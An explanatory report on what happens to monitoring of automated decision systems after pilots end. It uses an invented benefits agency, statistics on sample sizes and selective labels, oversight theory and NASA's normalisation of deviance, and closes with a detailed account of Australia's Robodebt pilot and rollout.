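# What happens to monitoring of automated systems after the pilot phase

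## Pilots, rollouts and what is meant by monitoring

Government agencies and companies that automate a decision often try the system on a small number of cases before they use it on all of them. During the trial, a project team watches the results closely because someone must soon decide whether to go ahead. Afterwards, that attention may continue, shrink or stop. This report is about who still checks a system once it is in routine use, and what they check.

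Three public cases are relevant. Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Until November 2019 it used income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights, to infer welfare debts. In the Netherlands, the benefits agency used a risk classification model from 2013 to 2019 to score applications for manual checking. Police forces have used crime-forecasting software, in some places after a field trial.

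Officials may not have monitored carefully at first and then stopped in every such case. The record does not always establish both that the careful monitoring took place and that it ended.

### The terms, followed through one invented agency

An agency that pays housing benefit might receive 200,000 applications a year and buy a program that scores each one for the likelihood that the applicant has misstated their income. The program flags the highest-scoring tenth for an officer to examine.

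The agency starts with a pilot, a trial on limited cases or for a limited time before a decision on wider use. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) similarly defines a pilot as a small-scale and usually short-term trial, and lists the decision on whether to scale up among a pilot's purposes. In the invented pilot, two offices run the program for six months on 4,000 applications, and officers check every application in full, whatever its score. They find 200 with a wrong income. The program had flagged 400 applications, of which 120 had a wrong income, so it caught 60% of the errors and missed 80.

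At the end, analysts write an evaluation, a one-off or periodic study of whether a system works and whom it harms. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, describes three types. A process evaluation would assess whether officers in the two offices used the scores as intended. An impact evaluation would assess whether those offices stopped more wrong payments than they would have without the program. A value-for-money evaluation would assess whether the gain justified the cost.

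The results look good, so the agency proceeds to rollout, the move from pilot to routine use on the full caseload. The program now flags 20,000 applications a year. Officers examine those and pay the other 180,000 without a full check.

From here on the agency needs monitoring, meaning continuing measurement of a system in use, with someone responsible for acting on the results. Measurements that nobody has the job of reading are not monitoring in this sense. Evaluators agree that monitoring is continuing, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group quotes a standard definition of it as "a continuing function" that collects data on specified indicators. There is less agreement about responsibility. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any type of measurement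 as monitoring, "potentially" continuous. Yet at the workshops held to prepare the report, one participant asked who could act on a problem once monitoring had found it. European law includes the responsible party in its definition. Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider (the organisation that makes an AI system, as opposed to the deployer that uses it) collects experience from use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

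Choosing what to measure is at least as important as deciding to measure. Suppose the housing agency tracks the monthly share of flagged applications that turn out to contain errors. The share was 30% in the pilot and is still 30% a year after rollout. Meanwhile, a change in local employment has doubled the errors among unflagged applications, from about 4,000 a year to 8,000, so the program now catches 43% of all errors instead of 60%. To detect this, the agency would need to fully check a random sample of all applications, regardless of the program's score. Even then, it would not learn why errors had increased. The OECD says that monitoring can track the direction, pace and size of a change but gives no evidence of why it is happening, which requires evaluation.

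In human review, a person checks one output at a time, before or after it takes effect. In the housing agency, an officer reads each flagged file before stopping a payment, and a second officer looks again if the applicant appeals. Both may do this well and still never notice that half the flags come from one town, because neither sees all the flags together. Human review can contribute to monitoring if someone counts how often the officers overrule the program, but it does not replace monitoring.

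An audit is an examination of a system by people who do not run it. In the third year, the national audit office takes 500 of the housing agency's files, asks how the agency chose the cut-off for a flag, publishes a report and leaves. In practice, the boundary between auditing and monitoring is blurred, and participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues asked what the difference was. Independence is also a matter of degree. For the riskier uses of AI in US federal agencies, OMB, the White House budget office, requires a reviewer who took no part in developing the system but works in the same agency, and so is hardly independent of the agency's interest in the system's success.

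The stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Rao and colleagues start the "post-deployment" period when a system is at least partly in operation, so it already includes a pilot that decides real people's claims. An applicant who loses a payment in month two is affected the same way whether or not the agency still considers the program a trial.

### What usually ends with a pilot

Much of the checking in a pilot depends on arrangements that have an end date. The Australian Treasury advises agencies to write a monitoring and evaluation plan with its own budget, named roles and a timeline tied to the pilot's. An agency that does this has a good plan for the pilot but needs another for routine use.

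The most visible loss after rollout is the project team. In the invented agency, five people spend six months on the program, and one of them knows why the cut-off is set at a tenth. After rollout they return to other work, and a benefits-processing department with targets for speed takes over the program.

The evaluation budget shrinks next, partly by design. According to the Australian Treasury, pilots will probably need a larger share of their budget for monitoring and evaluation than established programs do, because the approach is new and the decision to scale requires strong evidence. Some decline after rollout is therefore normal, and a falling budget alone is poor evidence of neglect. The test is whether the remaining money pays for a check that could still detect a serious fault. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation that runs trials of social programs, recommends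 choosing measurement tools during the pilot that the program can afford at full scale, so that learning can continue after the evaluation ends.

Handling every case by hand is the hardest part of a pilot to carry over into a rollout. Two offices checked 4,000 applications in six months, and the agency would have to work at 25 times that rate to check every application in the country. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding human checking alongside a rapid rollout among the barriers to monitoring AI systems. Saving labour is also often the main reason for buying the system. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reported that in Robodebt the government took people out of existing procedures so that it could raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year.

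The decision date also disappears, and this may be the least noticed loss. Under the Australian Treasury's scheme, managers must choose at the end of a pilot whether to scale up, adapt, test further or stop, and must document the evidence for their choice, so somebody has to read the results. Routine use has no such date unless someone schedules one. Regular evaluations would provide such dates, and the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, calls for them after full rollout, partly because some AI systems may improve or degrade over time. HM Treasury sets a lower minimum for policies in general, which is that even officials who are very confident that a policy will work should at least monitor its outcomes.

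Formal requirements can become stricter after a pilot, whether or not agencies meet them in practice. In its memorandum M-25-21, OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards that US federal agencies must apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. Once the pilot ends, all the safeguards apply, including testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring and access to human review for people affected by a decision.

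### Four outcomes

Since "monitoring lapsed" can describe quite different histories, it helps to sort each case by what happened to the checks.

| What happened to the check | What a source has to establish | In the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| It ended with the pilot | The check ran during the pilot and stopped at or after rollout | Officers checked unflagged applications for six months and never again |
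| Nobody set it up | No such check existed, in the pilot or later | The pilot measured only how fast officers worked |
| It existed but failed to stop the system | Someone ran the check, but others misled or ignored them, or they had no power to intervene | An analyst reported the missed errors and managers filed the report |
| It continued | The check ran in routine use and someone acted on the results | The agency still draws a random sample, and changed the program when errors rose |

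These outcomes describe individual checks, since one system can show several outcomes and a single verdict on it would hide the differences. For example, an agency might drop its random sample, keep its appeals officers and never have asked whether the program treats some neighbourhoods worse than others.

Documents often don't mention a check after rollout, which makes it hard to tell whether the check stopped, never existed, or continued without being recorded. The first row of the table needs positive evidence both that the check was done during the pilot and that it was not done later.

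When a check existed but failed, the right remedy also depends on how it failed. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that an official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt. A stronger power to obtain documents might have helped there, but more frequent investigations alone would not have solved the problem. Where managers ignore an accurate warning, a duty to respond to it is more likely to be the remedy, and a monitor who can only advise may need the authority to suspend the system.

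### What each kind of evidence can show

Public inquiries are the best source on who knew about a problem, when they knew, and what they did with the knowledge. They can reconstruct events even when the participants would rather not describe them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found so little direct evidence that it relied at length on emails, briefs and other documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had thousands of documents from that inquiry, served notices to obtain more, and heard from more than 40 witnesses. But it examined the conduct of only six people in specific events of 2015, 2017 and 2018, and did not reopen the scheme as a whole.

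A deeper limit is that governments set up inquiries after disasters. Suppose that 60 agencies run automated checks without monitoring them, and that five of these agencies cause a scandal. Five inquiries would each find that monitoring was missing, and a reader might conclude that its absence leads to scandal. The other 55 agencies would not appear in the evidence. Some of them may be doing no harm, and others may be doing harm that nobody has noticed because nobody is measuring it. Inquiries can therefore show how a check failed in one place, but not how common such failures are. Databases of AI incidents have a similar bias because, as one participant told Rao and colleagues, they depend heavily on news coverage.

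Audits come closer to a count, because an auditor can ask the same questions about many systems, including ones that have caused no trouble, and report how many meet a standard. *Section 5 Pilot Design* (2016), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses this method on a subject unrelated to AI, a pilot meant to reduce paperwork for recipients of US federal money. GAO compared the plans with five practices for a good pilot: measurable objectives, a stated method of assessment, a design that can scale, a plan for evaluating the results, and two-way communication with the people affected. Of the six tests planned for grant recipients, five had few or no details on how results might hold beyond the pilot.

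The same audit shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. Its count describes the test plan as of November 2015, because the health department running those tests supplied a revised plan at the end of March 2016, too late for GAO to review it fully before publication. An audit of a live system is also tied to one point in time, so it may establish that an agency had no monitoring in the month the auditors visited, but not whether it had any earlier. To find out whether monitoring had stopped or had never existed, auditors would have to visit more than once or find good records from the pilot.

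Unlike inquiries and audits, experiments can settle whether one thing causes another. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an automated system, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results can be attributed to the system. The UK government illustrates this with a hypothetical AI system that helps check grant applications, and notes that software makes such trials easier because an agency can control who gets access and when. It also acknowledges that few impact evaluations of AI have taken place so far.

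Tight control makes an experiment more convincing but tends to make its setting artificial. Participants might check a computer's advice for an hour, on cases with known answers, whereas an agency officer might be in their third year with the same program and have a queue of files to get through. A trial inside a real agency is more realistic, but the system has to stay fairly stable during the trial, and the trial usually ends before the long period of routine use begins.

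## What a pilot can show, and why checking tends to shrink afterwards

Suppose an agency tries an automated system on 1,000 cases, checks every one in full and finds no serious errors. It then uses the system for 20,000 decisions a week. The pilot result is encouraging, but a system that rarely makes serious errors could also handle 1,000 cases without making one. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how many such errors are still possible after the pilot.

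### The rule of three

If a system makes serious errors in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that a pilot of 1,000 cases has no serious errors is (1 − p)^1000. When p is 1%, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so an error-free pilot almost rules out an error rate that high. When p is 0.1%, the chance is 37%, so an error-free pilot would not be surprising.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p where the chance of 1,000 clean cases falls to 5%, which means solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So p is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The same steps give an upper bound of 3/n for any number n of clean cases, hence the name "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula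 to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication, provided the series had more than 30 patients.

Even if a pilot finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At 20,000 decisions a week, that would mean 60 serious errors a week, or about 3,100 a year.

The 60 is an upper bound, though, and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use whatever else they know about the risk, because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a later decision. Even an analyst who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would arrive at an average estimate of about 0.1% after 1,000 clean cases, or 20 errors a week. Experience with similar systems could justify a lower estimate. A manager may well be right to expect few errors after a clean pilot, but the pilot doesn't show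 that the system makes none.

The bound is also much looser for small groups within the pilot. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to separate age and gender groups as well as to whole trials. If 50 of the 1,000 pilot cases were people with irregular earnings, finding no errors among them would still allow an error rate of up to 6% for that group.

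A count of zero errors or harms means little unless the checks were thorough enough to find them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A six-month pilot cannot reveal an eviction that happens a year after a payment is wrongly stopped. And if officers check the system's output using the same mistaken rule as the system, they will miss the errors that rule causes, however many cases they check.

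### What continued checking costs

Since a pilot leaves so much open, the agency might go on fully checking some cases drawn by chance (a random audit sample). Suppose that 2% of decisions contain an error of some kind, most of them minor, and that the agency wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. It first has to choose how often it will tolerate being wrong. A common choice allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 2%, and a 20% chance of missing a real rise to 4% (statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula, which here becomes:

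n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / 0.02]² ≈ 390

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the two chosen risks. The square roots measure how much individual cases vary at each error rate, and the 0.02 in the denominator is the size of the change. Officers would check 390 cases, expect about 8 errors, and raise an alarm at 13 or more. A correction that NIST also recommends increases the sample to about 440.

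The number of decisions an agency needs to check depends little on its total caseload. An agency that makes 20,000 decisions a week could check 390 a month, fewer than one in 200. A small agency that makes 1,000 decisions a month would still need to check about 280, more than a quarter. Continued checking therefore requires reviewing the smallest share of decisions in the large systems that can do the most damage.

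The cost rises quickly when the agency asks harder questions.

| What the agency wants to know | Cases to check in full |
|---|---|
| Has the error rate risen from 2% to 4%? | About 390 per period |
| Has it risen from 2% to 3%? | About 1,400 per period |
| Has it risen from 2% to 4% in any of five regions, each tested separately? | About 1,950 per period |
| Has it risen from 2% to 4% in any of 30 subgroups (five regions, three age bands, two sexes)? | About 11,700 per period |
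| Does a harm that strikes one case in 10,000 occur at all, with a 95% chance of seeing it once? | About 30,000 |

Even the figure for 30 subgroups is too low. If the agency runs 30 separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect one or two false alarms every period when nothing has changed. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 30 tests at 5%, it would need about 830 cases per subgroup, or 25,000 in all. An agency that wants to know whether a system treats particular groups worse may have to choose a few groups in advance, or pool its samples over a year and wait longer for an answer.

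The last row uses the rule of three in reverse. For 3/n to equal 1 in 10,000, n must be 30,000. Random checks measure common errors well but often miss rare ones. At 20,000 decisions a week, a harm that rare would affect two people every week, yet a monthly sample of 390 would have only a 4% chance of including one of them.

### Selective labels, feedback and drift

An agency that tries to save money by relying on results it already collects in its ordinary work learns the true answer only for the cases the system picked out. This problem is known as selective labels. Medical researchers encountered it earlier and called it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients selected for a definitive test.

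*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem using bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. If judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those fail to appear, the failure-to-appear rate among released defendants is 15%. The rate for all 1,000 would be 10.5% if all 300 detained defendants would have appeared, and 40.5% if none of them would have. Ten thousand more cases handled the same way would not narrow this range.

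Statistical corrections often can't make up for the missing outcomes of unchecked cases. The usual method gives extra weight to checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones, but if officers never examine applications below a certain score, there are no such cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard adjustments often fail even when the records contain every factor that influenced the selection. They propose inferring some of the missing outcomes from experts' decisions where those decisions are consistent, which helps only to the extent that the experts are right.

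Feedback makes matters worse when a system's choices determine the data it later learns from. Imagine two towns in which 5% of applications contain an error. In the first year, officers check 600 applications in Northtown and 400 in Southtown, and find 30 errors and 20. The system treats Northtown as the bigger problem and moves 100 checks there each year, so in the second year officers find 35 errors and 15. By the fifth year all 1,000 checks are in Northtown, and each year's error counts have seemed to justify the shift. Dividing errors by checks would have exposed the mistake by showing a 5% rate in both towns, but only while officers still checked applications in Southtown. Crime forecasts based on arrest records raise the same concern.

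People may also change their behaviour in response to a system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models the two effects together. A decision-maker publishes a scoring model, which changes the population it scores, and then sees outcomes only for those who scored above the threshold. The paper describes using only the accepted cases as the naive solution.

Drift, a change over time in the cases, data or use of a system, can make a pilot result out of date even if the pilot was sound. Suppose a system decides 1% of cases wrongly for people with a steady salary and 11% for people with irregular earnings. If nine in ten pilot applicants have a steady salary, the overall error rate is 2%. If only seven in ten applicants do two years later, the overall rate doubles to 4%, even though the software and its error rate for each group have not changed.

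A random audit sample solves the selective-labels problem because its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole caseload, including cases that nobody suspected. Regular samples would also reveal the drift in the example, and a system trained on them would not treat Northtown's extra checks as extra errors.

If a full check takes two hours, 390 random checks a month occupy five or six full-time officers. Those officers would find more errors by checking flagged applications. In the housing agency described earlier, 30% of flagged applications contained a wrong income, compared with 5% of all applications, so 390 flagged files would yield about 117 errors and 390 random ones about 20. To a manager whose target is the number of errors found, random checking looks like a waste of good officers' time.

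Sometimes the burden of random sampling falls on the people sampled or on the public. A benefit claimant who has done nothing wrong must produce payslips because they were picked at random. To learn how rejected applicants would have behaved, a lender has to lend to some of them and absorb the defaults. To learn the same about detained defendants, a court would have to release some whom judges consider dangerous. A full random sample may be unacceptable in such cases. Randomising only among borderline cases is easier to defend, but it leaves the error rate among the rest unknown.

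### Patrols and fire alarms

These costs recur every month, and in most months the checks confirm that nothing has changed. Political scientists have studied how overseers respond to a similar trade-off. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies, which they called police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress looks for problems directly, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies on its behalf.

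Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, explain why patrols are hard to sustain. Direct monitoring takes time that legislators could spend on other things, and it defeats one of the main reasons for delegating, which is to let someone else do the work. An agency has the same problem when it buys software to save labour and then assigns officers to redo the software's decisions.

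In these terms, the checks in a pilot are a patrol, and the appeals and complaints that remain after rollout are a fire alarm. Moving from one to the other isn't necessarily neglect. Complaints can come from any case, so they may reveal a one-in-10,000 harm that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but only if the victim notices it and knows where to complain.

Those provisos matter a great deal. If the system makes 60 serious errors a week, which the clean pilot could not rule out, and half of the people affected notice and a fifth of those complain, the agency receives six complaints a week. Those six may not stand out among 500 complaints about everything else. People who are ill, or who don't read the language of the letter, will probably complain less than others, and hardly anyone complains about an error in their favour.

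Even an alarm that rings may be unreliable. Lupia and McCubbins count reports from both the agency itself and outside groups as fire alarms. They note that officials may be reluctant to reveal what they know, and that outsiders may misrepresent the facts to suit their own interests. They still conclude that legislators can learn enough to manage the authority they delegate, by designing institutions that affect the motives of those who report to them. For an automated system, that would be a reason to send complaints to someone other than the manager who runs it.

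Patrols still have effects that alarms may not replace. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' behavior and argues that scholars have too often overlooked them.

### How warnings become normal

Sometimes the checks continue but people stop treating the results as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in its booster rockets. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares that accident with the loss of Columbia in 2003 and finds the same pattern in how NASA handled the foam debris that struck Columbia.

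NASA's engineers knew about both problems for years. According to Vaughan, they repeatedly judged them acceptable because the signs of danger were hard to interpret at the time. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Other incidents were so unusual that engineers thought a repeat unlikely, and some kinds of damage became so frequent that they seemed a normal part of flying. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was no threat. In the case of the O-rings, Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to accept the risk.

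The shuttle also had something like a rollout. NASA declared it "operational" after its fourth experimental flight, and by the time of the Challenger launch it had flown 24 times without a failure. By the calculation behind the rule of three, four flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and 24 with a rate of up to 12%. Engineers knew more than the flight count alone shows, because they had plenty of other evidence, including tests of individual parts, but some of that evidence, such as the eroded O-rings, was a sign of danger.

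Formal review did not correct the error, because the reviewers depended on the project teams for their information. NASA put every launch through a four-tier readiness review that was adversarial and open to all. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from those overseeing it, even when nobody is concealing anything. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority, lost people as the flight rate rose, and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

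Some of the improvements that NASA made after Challenger were later undone. The usual explanation for such reversals is that attention wanes as daily work takes over, and people who check long runs of correct outputs may also become less alert. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how far waning attention was to blame at NASA, and also points to budget decisions by the White House and Congress. Her account rests on two disasters at one agency, so it explains how a warning can lose its force but doesn't show how often that happens.

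An agency that monitors an automated system could repeat the pattern with its random sample. Suppose it has agreed to investigate if the sample contains 13 or more errors. One month officers find 14, and a manager attributes them to a batch of badly scanned forms. The next month they find 11, which seems to confirm the explanation. After a few swings like this, the agency raises the threshold to 16 because 13 "always turns out to be nothing". Some alarms will be false. With monthly tests at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. That is a reason to plan for investigations in advance, and to require someone outside the project to approve any change in the threshold.

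Financial pressure can also reduce checking. In Vaughan's account, NASA would halt flights for a clear threat, but its schedule and resources left no room for a thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Governments add to this pressure when they book a system's savings in advance, as Australia did with Robodebt. Suppose a finance ministry expects a system to recover 10 million dollars a year and cuts the agency's budget by that amount from the start. An audit then finds that a fifth of the recoveries are wrong. Without the cut, the agency would still have gained 8 million. Now it must find 2 million from other services and pay for the audit out of a smaller budget, which gives its managers a reason not to order one.

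### When it is sound to check less

Reducing the checks can also be the right decision, since officers' time is limited and a good record is evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose an agency has an old system that has passed 50,000 random checks without a serious error, and a new system that nobody has checked. Another 1,000 clean checks would lower the upper bound on the old system's serious error rate from 0.0060% to 0.0059%. The same 1,000 clean checks on the new system would establish a bound of 0.3% where there was none. Checking both equally would waste effort on the old system that could uncover real harm in the new one, and would put honest people through checks from which the agency would learn almost nothing.

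Manufacturers have reduced inspection on this reasoning for decades. According to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990), Harold Dodge introduced skip-lot sampling in 1955. Under this method, inspectors skip some later lots (batches of a product) when earlier ones have passed. US agricultural rules still permit it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Description and qualification*, inspectors may formally examine just a half or a quarter of lots, provided they can expect all the lots to be of essentially the same quality.

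The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) tied reductions in inspection to a record of good results and specified in advance what would reverse them. Inspectors could move from normal to reduced inspection once ten consecutive lots had passed, the total number of defects in the samples was below a set limit, and production was steady. They had to return to normal inspection if a single lot was rejected or production became irregular or delayed. If two of five or fewer consecutive lots failed under normal inspection, inspection became stricter than normal. The standard also cautioned that its plans did not suit products whose defects must be as rare as a few per million.

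The savings and risks of tapering checks depend heavily on whether quality is predictable. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated the testing of army ammunition under several patterns of quality. In one skip-lot plan, after six lots in a row passed, testers tested each later lot with a probability of one in ten until one failed. When quality was stable and acceptable, there were no bad lots to miss, and the plan saved 87% of the tests. When quality varied unpredictably from lot to lot, the plan saved 70% of the tests, but the share of bad lots accepted rose from 30% under full testing to 80%. When quality varied but followed a trend, that share rose only from 16% to 20%, because one failure was a useful sign that more would follow.

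Boarnet and Powell also designed a plan in which old evidence loses weight. For each lot that testers skip, the formula reduces the influence of all earlier results by a fifth, so confidence falls and a new test becomes more likely. Unlike a simple count of clean cases, this accounts for the fact that a good record from two years ago is weaker evidence about a system today than one from last month.

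Tapering checks on automated decisions is soundest when the cases are stable, errors are visible to someone who can report them, and the agency can reverse the harm. Consider an agency that makes 20,000 decisions a week and moves from monthly to quarterly samples of 390. It saves 780 checks a quarter, or 1,560 hours of work. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% just after a sample, the agency may discover the change two months later than it would have with monthly samples, after about 3,500 additional wrong decisions. The saving may justify that risk if the errors are small underpayments that claimants can see on their statements and the agency can repay with interest, but not if they are wrongful evictions.

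The case for tapering weakens as soon as one of the conditions fails. A new benefit rule or software update can immediately make the old record irrelevant, so full checks should resume after either. When the people affected by errors can't see them, fewer checks will find fewer errors, and the record will look better only because there is less checking. Irreversible harm requires the most caution, because finding the fault later doesn't help the people already harmed. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping the inspection of any lots where any increase in accepted bad lots could have serious consequences for the user, in their case a soldier.

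## Robodebt: what the inquiries found about the pilot and the rollout

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer system compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and the government demanded repayment where the figures didn't seem to match. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme and ran the payments. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments. Officers did far less of the checking after the pilot, but the pilot already relied on the calculation that made the debts wrong.

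### How income averaging created debts

Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figure for a job could cover a whole year, so Human Services divided it evenly across the fortnights.

For example, a person might earn A$13,000 from July to December, lose the job, and claim benefit from January to June, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. This person would owe nothing, but the scheme would spread the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat them as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to about A$2,500.

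The result depended heavily on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported a job lasting from July to December, the same sum would come to A$1,000 a fortnight, all of it earned before the person claimed, and there would be no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Even exact dates helped only people who earned the same amount every fortnight.

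Averaging income is sometimes legitimate. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials used it fairly rarely before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. If a recipient confirmed that they had earned a regular wage all year, the average fairly reflected their income in each fortnight.

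### What officers did before 2015

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission, officers selected about 20,000 files each year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation, and if there wasn't, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that averaging apparently led to few overestimates under this system and few, if any, complaints.

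The officers could not keep up with the mismatches. In November 2014 a manager wrote that tax data for a single year had matched 260,000 people, and that the department could review about 30,000 of them. The backlog for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013 was 866,857 cases, which would have taken officers 29 years to review at that rate. A 2016 government briefing set out a plan to finish them in four years.

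To work that fast, the department handled most cases without an officer and without contacting the employer. Recipients now had to disprove the tax office's figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. The Royal Commission found that staff also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

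The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must conceal large debts. This assumption was doubtful, and a form of the selective-labels problem, because officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the money.

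### What the department knew before the pilot

Human Services tested averaging on paper in 2014. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amount officers calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department. A difference of one dollar would count, so this figure doesn't measure the size of the errors. According to a planning document from the same period, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, averaging increased debts by 13%. With an overall increase of that size, some people who owed nothing could still receive demands for thousands of dollars.

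Social Services asked its advisers whether the averaging method was legal. In November 2014 a policy adviser replied that it did "not accord with legislation" and that the department could not defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. In December a departmental lawyer advised more cautiously that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and any legal changes it needed. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging. It stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission called that statement false. The committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

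The pilot began the following month. By then the cabinet committee had approved the full scheme, and the government was about to put the savings in its budget. Officials could still delay the launch or repair the software, but to stop the scheme they would have had to tell ministers that A$1 billion or more in savings did not exist.

### The 2015 pilot

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the pilot was meant to test the scheme's assumptions and develop the software. Staff proposed to send each person a letter with the tax office's income figures and, if the person didn't reply, to spread the income evenly over the period of employment. An official responsible for the means test agreed, on condition that people could first correct the figures and that this averaging was the last resort. Since the department no longer planned to ask employers first, the only step before averaging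 was asking the recipient.

In the pilot, officers did by hand what the software would later do. They could notice an oddity in a file, but when people did not answer, they applied the same rule as the software.

The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that, according to a departmental brief, 58% of people in the 1,000-person pilot did not respond to the department's letter. In a May 2015 email, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, suggested that these people were "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later accepted before the Royal Commission that some might never have received it. Many letters concerned old debts, and the department sent them to whatever address it still had on file.

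Commissioner Catherine Holmes put to Ryman the more cynical reading that the department went ahead because so many people's silence would let it raise debts against them. Ryman denied that the department wanted this outcome. In a passage reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission called the pilot's results "alarming" because they implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. That would be about 520,000 of the planned interventions.

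Human Services drafted a final report on the pilot in August 2015. The draft showed clearly that the process used averaging, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no sign that anyone had shared it with Social Services, whose advisers had objected to averaging. In November, Human Services proposed extending the scheme to two more years of data and another 780,000 people, citing its "successful compliance outcomes". The government announced an extension in December and expected it to save A$1.3 billion over three years.

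According to the Royal Commission, senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount of money saved. Neither measure could be used to identify false debts. If a recipient paid a wrong demand without disputing it, it counted as a completed review and a saving.

### The rollout of September 2016

The department released the online system to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone in September. The last part of the limited release involved about 1,000 people, after which the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual program that ran alongside it. Staff had also not tested the online screens on members of the public, which they planned to do in 2017.

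Scott Britton, who managed the compliance branch, gave evidence about the launch to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in 2025. He said the system was not ready because its software was incomplete, the letters did not work well, and many people could not deal with the department online. By his account, Malisa Golightly, a more senior official, pressed him to launch, and he resisted until he went on leave in September 2016. While away, he learned that the department had ended the pilot and launched the system. He looked for another job and left in November.

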